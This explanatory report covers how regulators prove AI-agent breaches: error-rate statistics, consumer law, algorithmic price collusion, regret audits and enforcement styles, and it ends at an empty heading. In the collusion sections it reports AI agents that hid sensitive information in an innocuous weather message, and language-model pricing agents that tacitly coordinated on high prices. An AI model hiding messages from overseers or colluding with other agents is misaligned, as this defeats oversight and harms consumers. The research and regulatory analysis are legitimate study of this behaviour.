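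Scientists often treat a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Nine errors in 500 would not meet that standard, because an agent that complies with the limit would have a 6.7% chance of doing at least that badly. But a court has to decide whether a breach is more likely than not, and the 6.7% can't settle that because it is not the probability that the agent complies.

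A comparison between an agent with a true error rate of 1% and one with a true rate of 1.8% comes closer to the legal question. The second agent is about 3.7 times as likely to make exactly 9 errors in 500 tests. After that result, a judge who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of a breach at about 79%. A more sceptical judge, who initially thought that only one such firm in ten broke its promise, would put it at 29%. If there were 18 errors in 1,000 tests instead, the sceptical judge would put it at 60%.

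This comparison makes the regulator's case look slightly stronger than it is, because 1.8% is the rate that best fits the results. Judges also rarely put numbers on their beliefs. Even so, a regulator whose evidence falls just short of a scientific threshold may have enough for a civil case. Doubling the number of tests will usually help more than arguing about the threshold.

The parties can avoid much of this argument by writing the test into the commitment. For instance, the firm could agree that it is in breach if its agent makes more than 15 errors on 1,000 randomly chosen requests. Both sides would know before signing that, by chance, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail about 5% of the time and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time.

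### Does the law tolerate any error rate?

If a retailer's staff used to get 1% of a million refund requests wrong each year and its new AI agent gets 0.1% wrong, the number of wronged customers has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000. Whether the retailer is now obeying the law depends on whether the law requires it to avoid misleading anyone or to take reasonable care.

The law on misleading practices in the EU and Britain imposes the strict duty, so each of the 1,000 wrong answers is a breach if it would probably have changed an ordinary customer's decision. In the UPC case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that once a practice meets the test for being misleading, the regulator does not also have to show that the firm fell short of professional care. The general Italian test of professional care therefore does not protect a careful firm whose chatbot misleads a customer.

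One objection to the strict duty is that it puts almost all large firms in breach of the law, including those whose systems make fewer mistakes than people do. If the retailer has done everything it reasonably could, a thousand findings of breach a year give it little useful guidance. Its lawyers might even advise it to keep its less accurate staff because their mistakes leave fewer records.

The court dealt with part of this objection by separating the breach from the penalty. When setting the penalty, national authorities can consider how often a mistake happened, whether the firm intended it and how much harm it did. A careful retailer might then have to correct the error and repay its customers but face little or no fine. This seems reasonable, since the customers have lost the same money however careful the retailer was. But a firm has to rely on the regulator's good sense, because the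 law sets no error rate below which it is safe.

Other rules depend on whether a firm took enough care. British law separately prohibits firms from falling below the standard of skill and care that customers can reasonably expect, if this is likely to affect customers' decisions. Following official guidance or an industry code helps a firm show that it met the standard, but may not be enough. A shop could break this rule if it never tested its AI agent or ignored complaints about it.

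Care also matters if British authorities prosecute. Misleading customers can be a crime even if the firm did not intend it. But the firm has a defence if it proves that the offence was due to a mistake, another party's act or some other cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A shop whose provider changed the model overnight might succeed with this defence if it had tested the agent thoroughly and checked the agent's refusals every day. The defence does not apply in civil cases, so the shop could be acquitted but still have to repay its customers.

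| Law | Can a careful firm still be in breach? |
|---|---|
| EU law on misleading practices, including in Italy | Yes, but its care can reduce the penalty |
| British civil law on misleading practices | Yes |
| British duty of professional diligence | No, if its care met the expected standard |
| British criminal law on misleading practices | No, if it proves the due diligence defence |
| American law on deception | Yes, though the FTC does not treat every wrong output as a breach |
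| Negligence claims, as in the Air Canada case | No |

Neither answer fits general-purpose chatbots well. A shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy gives customers false information about their rights, but when DeepSeek's chatbot gets a date in Roman history wrong, the error will rarely affect what anyone buys. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) focused on an earlier decision, whether to sign up for a chatbot at all. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026) concludes from the Italian cases that how a company communicates the risk of errors matters, not only the fact that errors occur. On that approach, a company can comply without reaching any particular level of accuracy, as long as it is open about the risk.

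The 1,000 breaches still count even if the retailer follows the CMA's advice on testing and monitoring its agent. But the retailer will probably find them sooner, and it will have records to show the CMA if the agency asks what it did about them.

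## Telling coordinated pricing algorithms from competing ones

Competition law bans agreements between rivals but generally does not ban high prices, and pricing programs may keep prices high without any agreement. Regulators also have no agreed right answer to check a price against, as they do for a refund decision. Coordinated pricing is therefore the hardest breach to prove.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product to 10 customers a day, and supplying it costs them nothing. They set prices in whole pounds. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge £3, each earns £15 a day. One of them could cut its price to £2, serve all 10 customers and earn £20 that day. But if the other follows the next day, each earns £10 a day from then on. After two days, the seller that cut its price has earned £30, the same as if it had stayed at £3,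 and it earns £5 less on every later day. Sellers that foresee this may both keep their prices at £3, even if they have never communicated.

Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is generally lawful in most countries. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American appeals court's 1988 explanation that courts tolerate such pricing because it is close to impossible to devise a remedy that a judge could enforce, not because the pricing is desirable. A judge can hardly order a shop to ignore a competitor's prices, even though a judge can order two sellers to stop phoning each other.

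Algorithmic collusion means that pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. The CMA describes four routes to it, following the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. People may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, or rivals may share information through a common hub. Programs may also react to each other so predictably that no firm gains by cutting prices, or they may learn to coordinate by themselves.

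### Agreements that software carries out

In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The CMA calls this kind of conduct "unambiguously illegal". The software hardly changes what the regulator must prove, which is that the sellers agreed.

A pricing rule alone would seldom be enough to prove coordination, because a shop may decide for itself to match a competitor's price and never go below it. If the regulator also finds an email in which the two shops agree to use that rule, the rule becomes evidence that they carried out a cartel agreement.

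### The hotel investigation

A third party, such as an algorithm provider, can act as a hub between rivals by passing on their information, recommending prices based on it, or setting the prices itself. Under British law, exchanging information indirectly in this way can be illegal. According to the CMA, a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it that the recommendation did. The provider can be liable too. The American settlement with RealPage also addresses indirect exchange, by restricting the private data that the company's rent software may use.

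The CMA is investigating whether three hotel chains shared competitively sensitive information through a hub. According to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), it opened the case on 24 February against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar, which owns the suspected hub, a hotel data analytics tool called STR.

The CMA defines information as competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a rival's competitive strategy. Whether figures meet this definition depends partly on how old they are and how many firms they combine, as with the Agri Stats reports. Suppose a data company sends two hotels their average room price. A hotel that charges £150 and sees an average of £160 can work out that the other charges £170. If the average covered 20 hotels, the hotel would learn very little about any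 other hotel's price.

The CMA has not yet decided whether it has enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, the document that sets out a provisional finding of infringement. Its timetable set aside February to August 2026 for an initial investigation to gather information. CoStar and IHG have said they will cooperate, according to Reuters' *UK watchdog probing Hilton, IHG, Marriott, CoStar for data sharing* (2026). In September 2025, CoStar, Hilton, Marriott and others defeated an American consumer lawsuit over data sharing, but the CMA is treating its case as separate from proceedings elsewhere.

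To find an infringement, the CMA would need to show what information passed through STR and why that information could weaken competition, even if nobody at Hilton discussed prices with anybody at Marriott. Investigators can look for evidence of the exchange and its possible effects in contracts, reports and data files, which makes coordination through a hub like STR much easier to prove than coordination between separate programs.

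### High prices without an agreement

A shop might set its pricing program to match any price cut within a minute and to follow any increase. Its rival soon learns that it can't win customers by cutting prices and won't lose them by raising prices. Both shops may then charge more than they would if each had to guess what the other would do.

The British ban on restrictive agreements covers this conduct only if it amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly cooperate. A shop that chose its matching rule alone has probably done neither. The CMA can also use a market investigation to examine a whole market and remedy weak competition without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. The remedy changes how the market works but does not penalise past conduct.

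The law is least clear when programs learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The CMA accepts that an advanced system told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate, but does not say whether that would be illegal. It also mentions experiments by Motwani and colleagues (2024), in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. In a case like that, a regulator could at least cite the message as evidence of communication, even though no person meant to send it.

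### Simulated sellers

Most of the evidence for self-taught coordination comes from simulations. Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known ones in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, round after round. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much each price is worth in each situation. After every round the program adjusts one entry:

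new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (profit + *γ* × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here *α* controls how fast the program learns, and *γ* controls how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks another at random. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, these random choices became rarer over time.

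The market with 10 customers shows how such a table can come to favour high prices. With a *γ* of 0.9, staying at £3 for ever is worth 15 / (1 − 0.9) = £150. If the rival always follows a cut, cutting to £2 and then sharing the market at that price for ever is worth 20 + 0.9 × 100 = £110. A program that learns these values will stay at £3.

The programs in the simulations could remember the previous round's prices. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reports that they learned to play "tit-for-tat", in which each responded to a low price with a low price, and that this kept prices high. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and an investigator reading the source code would have found no intent to collude.

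Programs with no memory of rivals' prices can also overcharge by mistake. Suppose a seller's program tries £2 on a day when its rival charges £1. It sells nothing and records £2 as a bad price, although £2 would have earned £20 on a day when the rival charged £3. Asker and colleagues, whose work Hartline describes, compared programs that learned only from the price they had charged with programs that also learned what every other price would have earned. The programs with the extra information reached competitive prices, while the others stayed above them.

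### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce. The best-known study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), examined pricing software at petrol stations in Germany. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The software increased profit margins at stations with local competitors, but in places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had only helped each station judge demand better, a single adopter should have gained as well.

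This pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition. But the study cannot show whether they learned to coordinate, reacted predictably or came from the same supplier. A regulator would need to know this to determine which law applied.

### Sellers built on language models

Q-learning programs need long training before they price well, and a competitor may be able to exploit them. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models, which need no special training, would also keep prices high. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes their design and repeats part of it with a different model.

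In each of 300 rounds, two agents built on GPT-4 set their prices. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist that controlled both firms about 1.93.

Fish and colleagues told all their pricing agents to maximise long-run profit. They also told some to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and reminded others that lower prices usually increase sales. Neither wording mentioned competitors as possible partners. They ran 21 markets with each wording. Both groups charged more than the competitive price, but the agents with the first instruction charged much more and earned profits close to a monopolist's.

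Many of the agents' notes expressed a wish to avoid a price war, which suggested a possible cause. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced the notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and reran the next step. Prices rose significantly. This experiment provides much stronger evidence than finding the words in a log, and no investigator could perform it on a human manager.

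Garra repeated the experiment and got weaker results. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and the instruction to protect profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but went above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the reminder that lower prices sell more, the average price fell below the competitive level. How much language models overcharge therefore depends heavily on which model a firm uses and how it words the instructions.

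### Conditions that high prices depend on

Several recent studies suggest that coordination is fragile unless the programs have a lot in common. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that differences between agents weakened coordination. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that prices in the Keppo study were about 22% too high with similar agents, but only 7% to 10% too high with varied ones.

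Carissimo and colleagues asked whether competing firms would choose the settings that lead to high prices. They modelled two software designers who each choose a Q-learning program's learning speed, rate of experimentation and weight on future profit. With ten values for each setting, each designer had 1,000 options. They simulated all one million pairings 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run.

Only one pairing was stable, meaning neither designer could earn more by changing only their own settings. Its prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The highly collusive results required the designers to tune their programs jointly, which Carissimo and colleagues regard as explicit collusion. If they are right, investigators should focus more on who chose the settings than on what the programs learned. But the result comes from a very simple market in which the cheaper seller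 takes every customer. The researchers also counted profits earned during learning, so programs were penalised for losing money while trying out prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues judged their programs after they had learned.

The timing of price changes also affects whether programs coordinate. In most simulations, the programs change their prices simultaneously or take turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let them change prices at random moments instead. Programs that ignored their rivals' prices stopped coordinating. Those that knew only a rival's average price since their own last change coordinated only if they often updated together. Coordination survived when each program could see the other's current price, as a shop can by downloading a competitor's web page.

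This casts doubt on a rule in Western Australia that has required petrol stations since 2001 to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, so that drivers can compare them. Most academic studies have linked the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations choose when to change them, and its policy strengthened competition. A regulator worried about pricing programs could require random delays between price changes without having to prove that anyone colluded.

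Pricing software that ignores competitors sometimes drifts towards high prices, so another suspicion is that firms might profit from using it deliberately. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found that this strategy does not last in their model. A seller that includes rivals' prices when it estimates demand earns more than one that leaves them out, so every seller has a reason to include them. Once all do, prices settle at the competitive level.

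These studies suggest that unrelated programs are less likely to coordinate spontaneously than the early simulations indicated. They are less reassuring about rivals that rent the same program, because one supplier can give them all the same model, settings and update schedule.

### What prices alone can show

A price screen is a statistical test that looks for signs of coordination in market data. The simplest kind compares prices with an estimate of the competitive price. This comparison worked in the simulations because the researchers had written the formulas for cost and demand. For a real petrol station, a regulator must estimate both, and a cost estimate that is 5p a litre too low can make a competing station appear to be colluding.

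Regulators can also screen for prices that move together. If two petrol stations raise their prices by 5p on the same morning, they may be coordinating, or the wholesale price may have risen by 5p the night before. The regulator can subtract the effect of known common costs and check whether the remaining movements match, but a shared cost it has overlooked could still make competing stations look coordinated.

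A third approach is to examine how a program reacts when its rival cuts prices. A sharp response can suggest coordination, which needs some form of punishment for price cuts, but competing shops match price cuts too. In Garra's experiment, after a rival raised its price by 10 cents, agents that had been reminded to undercut raised theirs by about 1.7 cents, compared with 0.8 cents for the agents that charged more. Epivent and Lambin (2024), cited by Conjeaud and colleagues, found that learning programs "punish" price increases as well as cuts, even when they charge less than the competitive price.

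### Regret audits

A regret audit tests something that is easier to determine from data: whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The extra money it could have earned is its regret, and a seller that competes as hard as it can should have almost none. Hartline developed the audit with several colleagues and proposes it as a way to regulate pricing programs.

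The version he recommends is called swap regret. It considers every rule for replacing one price with another, such as "whenever you charged £3, charge £2 instead", and measures the gain from the best rule. For a seller that charged price *p*ᵢ on day *i*, over *n* days:

swap regret = the maximum, over all rules *f*, of (1/*n*) × the sum, from *i* = 1 to *n*, of [*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*ᵢ)) − *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ)]

Here *u*ᵢ(*p*) is what the seller would have earned on day *i* at price *p*, given its rivals' actual prices that day, and *f*(*p*) is the price the rule substitutes for *p*. If the program chooses prices at random, the formula averages over the program's probabilities.

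In the market with 10 customers, the audit gives these results:

| Both sellers charge | Each earns per day | Best alternative for one seller | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | £15 | Charge £2 and earn £20 | £5 |
| £2 | £10 | None is better (£1 also earns £10) | £0 |
| £1 | £5 | None is better | £0 |

£2 passes only because the sellers must price in whole pounds. If they could price in pence, a seller at £2 could switch to £1.99, take every customer and earn £19.90, so its regret would be £9.90. Only prices of 2p or less would then pass, which makes sense for a product that costs nothing to supply.

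A simpler measure compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. It can miss coordination that comes and goes. Suppose both sellers charge £3 for five days and then £1 for five days, and each earns £100. A seller that had charged £2 throughout would also have earned £100, all of it in the first five days, and no other single price would have earned more. Regret is therefore zero by this measure. But a seller that had replaced £3 with £2 and kept £1 would have earned £125, so its swap regret is £25, or £2.50 a day.

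To run the audit, the regulator needs data on prices and sales but not the source code, so the firm can keep its program secret. Any seller can comply without help from its rivals by using a learning program whose swap regret shrinks towards zero, which computer scientists have known how to build since the 1990s. A seller may also use private information about demand, as long as it makes the best use of it.

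The data has to show what other prices would have earned, so the program must occasionally try them. Hartline gives the number of rounds that a reliable test needs as roughly:

*n* ≈ (*k* × *P* / (*a* × *r*))² × log(*k* / *δ*)

In this formula, *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *a* the lowest probability with which the program tries any price, *r* the regret the regulator will accept, and *δ* the chance of a wrong result. The test passes sellers with a regret of up to *r* and fails those with more than 2*r*. It may pass or fail sellers between those limits.

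Halving either the acceptable regret or how often the program tries each price quadruples the number of rounds needed. For example, a seller might have ten prices up to £10 and try each at least 1% of the time. With an acceptable regret of 50p per round and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2 billion rounds, not counting a constant that it omits. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit may need far less data. Even so, the method suits large online marketplaces much better than small petrol stations.

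### What a failed or passed audit proves

The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed. A seller at £3 has a regret of £5 because a cut to £2 would have earned £20 if the rival had kept its price the same. But the seller may have stayed at £3 because it expected the rival to cut its price too. That decision was sensible when judged over several weeks, but the audit still fails the seller for it.

Hartline accepts this consequence because he defines competitive behaviour as the best response to what rivals charge now. By that definition, a seller who deliberately leads prices upwards is not competing, and neither is one who charges too much out of ignorance. The definition avoids guesses about intent, but it does not match existing law. A failed audit shows that a seller could have competed harder, but not that it agreed to stop competing, so under current law it would be a reason to look for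 emails and shared data. The failure would be a breach in itself only under a new rule that required low regret.

A seller may wrongly pass the audit if the regulator does not know its costs. Hartline's method picks the cost that makes the seller's prices look most competitive. Suppose both sellers in the example charge £3 and have no costs, but the regulator assumes that each unit costs them £1. Each then appears to earn 5 × £2 = £10 a day, and would appear to earn the same amount, 10 × £1, by cutting its price to £2. The audit therefore finds no regret. Hartline reports that he and his colleagues saw this kind of error in a simulation where prices settled at a level that would have been competitive for firms with higher costs. A regulator with the power to demand cost records could avoid much of the problem.

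### Coordination that leaves each firm's prices normal

Xu and colleagues describe coordination that most existing tests would miss even with perfect data. It changes only how often competitors make the same choice at the same time, without raising anyone's typical price.

Their setting is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each bid anything from £0 to £100, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about £67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages £50, so the seller loses about £17 per auction. In both cases, each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between £0 and £100. A test that examines one bidder at a time and gives false alarms 5% of the time will therefore flag the matching pair only 5% of the time, however many auctions it covers.

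A regret audit could in principle detect such bidders, because each would often have gained by bidding differently, but honest bidders in a noisy market also make bids they could have improved on. Xu and colleagues found that coordinated bidders had no more regret than honest ones, so an audit with a threshold loose enough to pass honest bidders would also pass coordinated ones. This finding comes from simulations, not a general proof, and it assumes that the unexplained variation in honest bids consists largely of mistakes. If the variation instead reflected private information that bidders used well, honest bidders would have less regret and the audit might work.

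Firms might coordinate in this way without knowing it if they used the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers, each with three different instructions, in 200 rounds of a simulated auction. They compared the part of each bid that public information could not explain. The average correlation was 0.053 between two agents built on the same model and 0.0001 between agents built on different models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The effect is real but small, and it weakened when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers, a setting that a regulator could specify.

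Comparing bidders with each other, rather than one at a time, reveals coordination in simulations, but it works less well in practice because honest competitors often bid alike. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, where specialist firms compete to assemble blocks of transactions. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen for that auction could flag only correlations above a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81. That is far higher than any correlation the researchers saw among the language models, and more data would not lower the threshold. The most suspicious pairs had correlations of up to 0.992, but in each pair one operator was lawfully running both identities.

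### Counting independent decision-makers

Lawful and unlawful behaviour can leave the same traces, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For ten separately owned shops with equal shares, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one owner controls six of them, customers still see ten shops, but the index rises to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

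On one day of the Ethereum auction, counting 40 bidding identities as separate bidders gave a concentration index of 0.0655, about the same as a market with 15 equal firms. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 bidders and raised the index to 0.2277, closer to a market with four or five equal firms. Also merging bidders that behaved almost identically raised it to 0.2782.

These figures cover a single day, and the labels that link identities to operators exist only for bidders that have won at least once. Merging bidders by behaviour alone was unreliable, and at one setting it joined two operators that had different labels. The Ethereum bidders do not run language models, so although the auction shows that honest bids can be hard to tell from coordinated ones, it does not show that AI agents are coordinating there.

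Applying the idea to pricing software would take more judgement. If 60 landlords use one program and accept every rent it recommends, a regulator could reasonably count them as one decision-maker. If they reject half of the recommendations, the right number is somewhere between one and 60. The count could help the regulator choose which markets to investigate, but it would not prove a breach.

### Penalties on language-model sellers

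Garra tested three ways to lower the prices that language-model sellers charge. He used the same two-seller market, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and both wordings of the instructions, and ran each combination seven times.

One group of agents had instructions warning that someone was monitoring the market. Another faced a penalty modelled on damages in cartel cases. In each round, a simulated regulator multiplied a seller's accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection, which rose with prices, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. A seller with an accumulated overcharge of 20 and a 10% probability of detection, for example, lost 2. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only their reduced profits. In the last group, Garra added a third seller that chose random prices centred on the old competitive level.

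| Treatment | Average price when told to protect profitability | Runs above the competitive price | Average price when told that lower prices sell more | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | 2 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.325 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price was 1.473 with two sellers and about 1.38 with the extra one. Without treatment, the agents told to protect profitability set prices 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The warning reduced this to 24% and the penalty to 8%. Towards the end of the runs, the penalty took only about 5% of these sellers' profits. Garra searched the agents' notes and found no clear sign that they had recognised it as a penalty.

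The extra seller had the largest effect, but it pushed prices below the competitive level, and a regulator cannot easily add a real competitor to a market. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only seven runs per group and a single model.

The penalty would also be hard to use outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, but a real regulator might underestimate an honest seller's costs and penalise it by mistake. The penalty would need a new law, because it applied to high prices whether or not the sellers had agreed on them.

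A firm can change its agent's instructions on its own initiative. The CMA suggests that businesses whose pricing tools use language models test how different wordings affect prices and include explicit constraints against collusion. Garra's results suggest that instructions alone may not be enough, since prices stayed above the competitive level after the warning in six of the seven markets whose agents were told to protect profitability.

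## Enforcement postures: advice, negotiation and prosecution

Once a regulator has proved the refund shop's 280 wrongful refusals, it could write to the shop explaining the 14-day rule, accept a promise to fix the agent and repay the customers, impose a fine, or go to court. A regulator's enforcement posture is its usual way of choosing between these responses. The British, Italian and American authorities enforce similar laws against misleading customers but have quite different postures. Much of the disagreement about postures stems from two theories of why firms obey the law.

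### Deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against what they risk losing. In its simplest form, a firm complies if:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the firm, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the law. Suppose a firm would gain £20 million by hiding a fee and faces a fine of £100 million. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected fine is £20 million and the firm only breaks even, so any higher chance should deter it. At 10%, the expected fine is £10 million and hiding the fee is profitable. The regulator can raise the expected fine back to £20 million by catching twice as many firms or by doubling the fine, and a bigger fine usually costs it less than more investigators.

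If the firm also has to refund the £20 million, it loses £120 million when the regulator catches it, so about a 17% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

Critics object that firms often make no such calculation. Nobody at the refund shop decided to refuse valid requests, but the threat of a fine could still have changed how carefully the shop checked its agent. Suppose daily checks would cost £10,000 a year and catch any fault before it did enough harm to attract a fine. Without them, the shop has a 20% chance of a serious fault each year, and the CMA has a 25% chance of finding and punishing it. If the fine would be £300,000, the most the CMA can impose on a shop with worldwide sales below £3 million, the expected fine is £15,000 a year, so the checks are worth paying for.

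Regulators cannot collect more money than a firm has. The FTC alleged that FBA Machine had defrauded people of more than $15 million by guaranteeing them income from online shops that used AI software. According to DiResta, the proposed settlement includes a judgment for $15.7 million, but suspends part of it because of the defendants' limited ability to pay. It also permanently bans the company and its owner from selling business opportunities, which can be effective even if they have no money left.

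### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that many firms want to obey the law and that treating them all as calculating offenders breeds resentment. They proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only if a firm resists, first to a warning, then to a fine, and finally to a severe penalty such as prosecution or the loss of a licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. Persuasion works better when the firm knows that the regulator can impose the severe penalties at the top.

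The approach can also make a small budget go further. Suppose 100 online shops break the same rule, each gaining £50,000, and the regulator can afford ten cases. If it picks ten shops at random, each shop has a 10% chance of punishment, so the fine must exceed £500,000 to deter it. If the regulator first writes to all 100 and 90 comply, it can pursue the ten that did not. A shop that ignores the letter is then certain to face a case, so a fine just above £50,000 is enough to deter it.

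This works only while most shops expect the others to comply. If all 100 ignored the letter, each shop's chance of facing a case would fall back to 10%, and ignoring it would make sense again. The regulator therefore needs either the power to impose a large fine or the money to bring many cases at once.

Critics usually object that starting with persuasion lets every firm break the rules once without penalty. A shop can hide fees until the regulator sends a letter, then stop and keep the money. Regulators can respond by punishing some firms without prior warning and ordering refunds for conduct before the letter. This restores some deterrence at the lower steps of the pyramid. The CMA's consumer work is a rough example of this mixed approach.

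### The CMA's letters and fines

The CMA mainly issued guidance and talked to businesses during the first seven months of its new powers, as Paul Weiss' *Consumer Protection in the Spotlight* describes. On 18 November 2025 the agency opened eight investigations and sent advisory letters to 100 businesses in 14 sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Price Check* (2025). Holiday firms received 19 of the letters, live events firms 15 and parking firms 14.

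An advisory letter describes a concern and leaves the firm to fix it, without finding that the firm has broken the law. But Travers Smith's *B2C businesses 5 key lessons from the CMA's recent consumer enforcement activity* warns that a firm that ignores the letter may face an investigation and then a higher fine. Not all eight firms under investigation had the chance to put things right quietly. Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer work, says the agency uses guidance to help the majority that want to comply and reserves enforcement for "egregious breaches".

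The first fines came in 2026. Mayer Brown's *We're Just Getting Started* (2026) gives the details of four of them:

| Firm | What the CMA objected to | Fine | Fine before the settlement discount | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | A compulsory £3 booking fee that appeared late in the online checkout | £4.2 million | £7 million | More than £760,000 |
| Marks Electrical | Charging for recycling and packaging removal unless customers opted out | £720,000 | £1.2 million | About £600,000 |
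| StubHub | How it presented compulsory ticket fees | £889,200 | About £1.48 million | Compulsory fees, with progress reports to the CMA for six months |
| Euro Car Parks | Repeatedly failing to answer a demand for information | £473,000 (under appeal) | None | None |

By late October the CMA had also fined the retailers Wayfair and Appliances Direct, and Gold's Gym, according to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026). In November it opened pricing investigations into Bannatyne Health Club, Secret Escapes and Caledonian Travel, according to EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026). The CMA has made no finding against those three.

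Becker's formula gives a rough estimate of how likely punishment had to be for these fines to deter. If the refunds equal what each firm gained, the AA would have expected to lose money on the booking fee only if it thought the chance of punishment was at least 15%. For Marks Electrical, the threshold is 45%. Without the 40% discount for settling, the thresholds would have been about 10% and 33%. In November 2025 the CMA opened eight cases and wrote to 100 other firms, so a firm that had attracted its attention had about a 7% chance of an immediate investigation. At that probability, neither fine would have deterred a firm that cared only about money.

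The comparison is too pessimistic in some ways. Hidden fees are easy to spot, so the chance of a case rises the longer a firm keeps charging them, and a letter raises it further. A firm that faces a case also gets bad publicity and pays legal fees. The CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, much higher than those it has imposed so far.

None of the fines in the table concerns an AI system. On AI agents, the CMA has so far stayed near the bottom of the pyramid, issuing guidance for businesses and holding talks with Meta about Muse.

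### Commitments in Italy

The AGCM negotiates more readily with AI companies. It closed its cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI in return for promises to warn users more clearly about false answers. If a company keeps such a promise, the AGCM does not fine it for its earlier conduct.

On Becker's theory, that is a weakness. If a firm expects its first case to end without a penalty, *F* is zero, and even certain detection gives it no reason to include the warning before the authority asks for it. Ayres and Braithwaite would see a sensible first step, because the companies were dealing with a new problem and the authority kept a heavier penalty for the next breach. Their argument is weaker for later chatbot companies, which could have read the earlier decisions.

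### The FTC and Rytr

The FTC's posture changed with the government. The FTC justified its 2024 order against Rytr's review-writing service by arguing that Rytr gave subscribers the means to deceive people, and that producing large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was itself unfair. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the government told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

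The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December. As DiResta explains, the agency found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that subscribers would use it unlawfully. The agency relied on the original dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now its chair, who had argued that the mere possibility of fraud did not make a generative AI tool illegal.

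The argument is clearly strong for a general writing assistant, which can write wedding speeches as well as fake reviews. It is weaker for a service dedicated to reviews, because a useful review depends on experience of the product, which the software lacks. One customer might give the tool an honest list of complaints about a toaster and ask for a readable paragraph, while another might ask for 50 glowing reviews of a toaster nobody has bought. The current FTC would need evidence that Rytr knew or should have known about the second customer, whereas the previous commission thought the design of the service was enough.

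The reversal may weaken other orders, even if it was justified. In the example with a £20 million gain and a £100 million fine, the firm broke even at a 20% chance of punishment. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a later government will cancel the fine, the fine's expected size falls to £70 million and the break-even chance rises to about 29%. A firm under an order may also put off expensive changes if it expects the order to be dropped after the next election.

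### What the FTC still pursues

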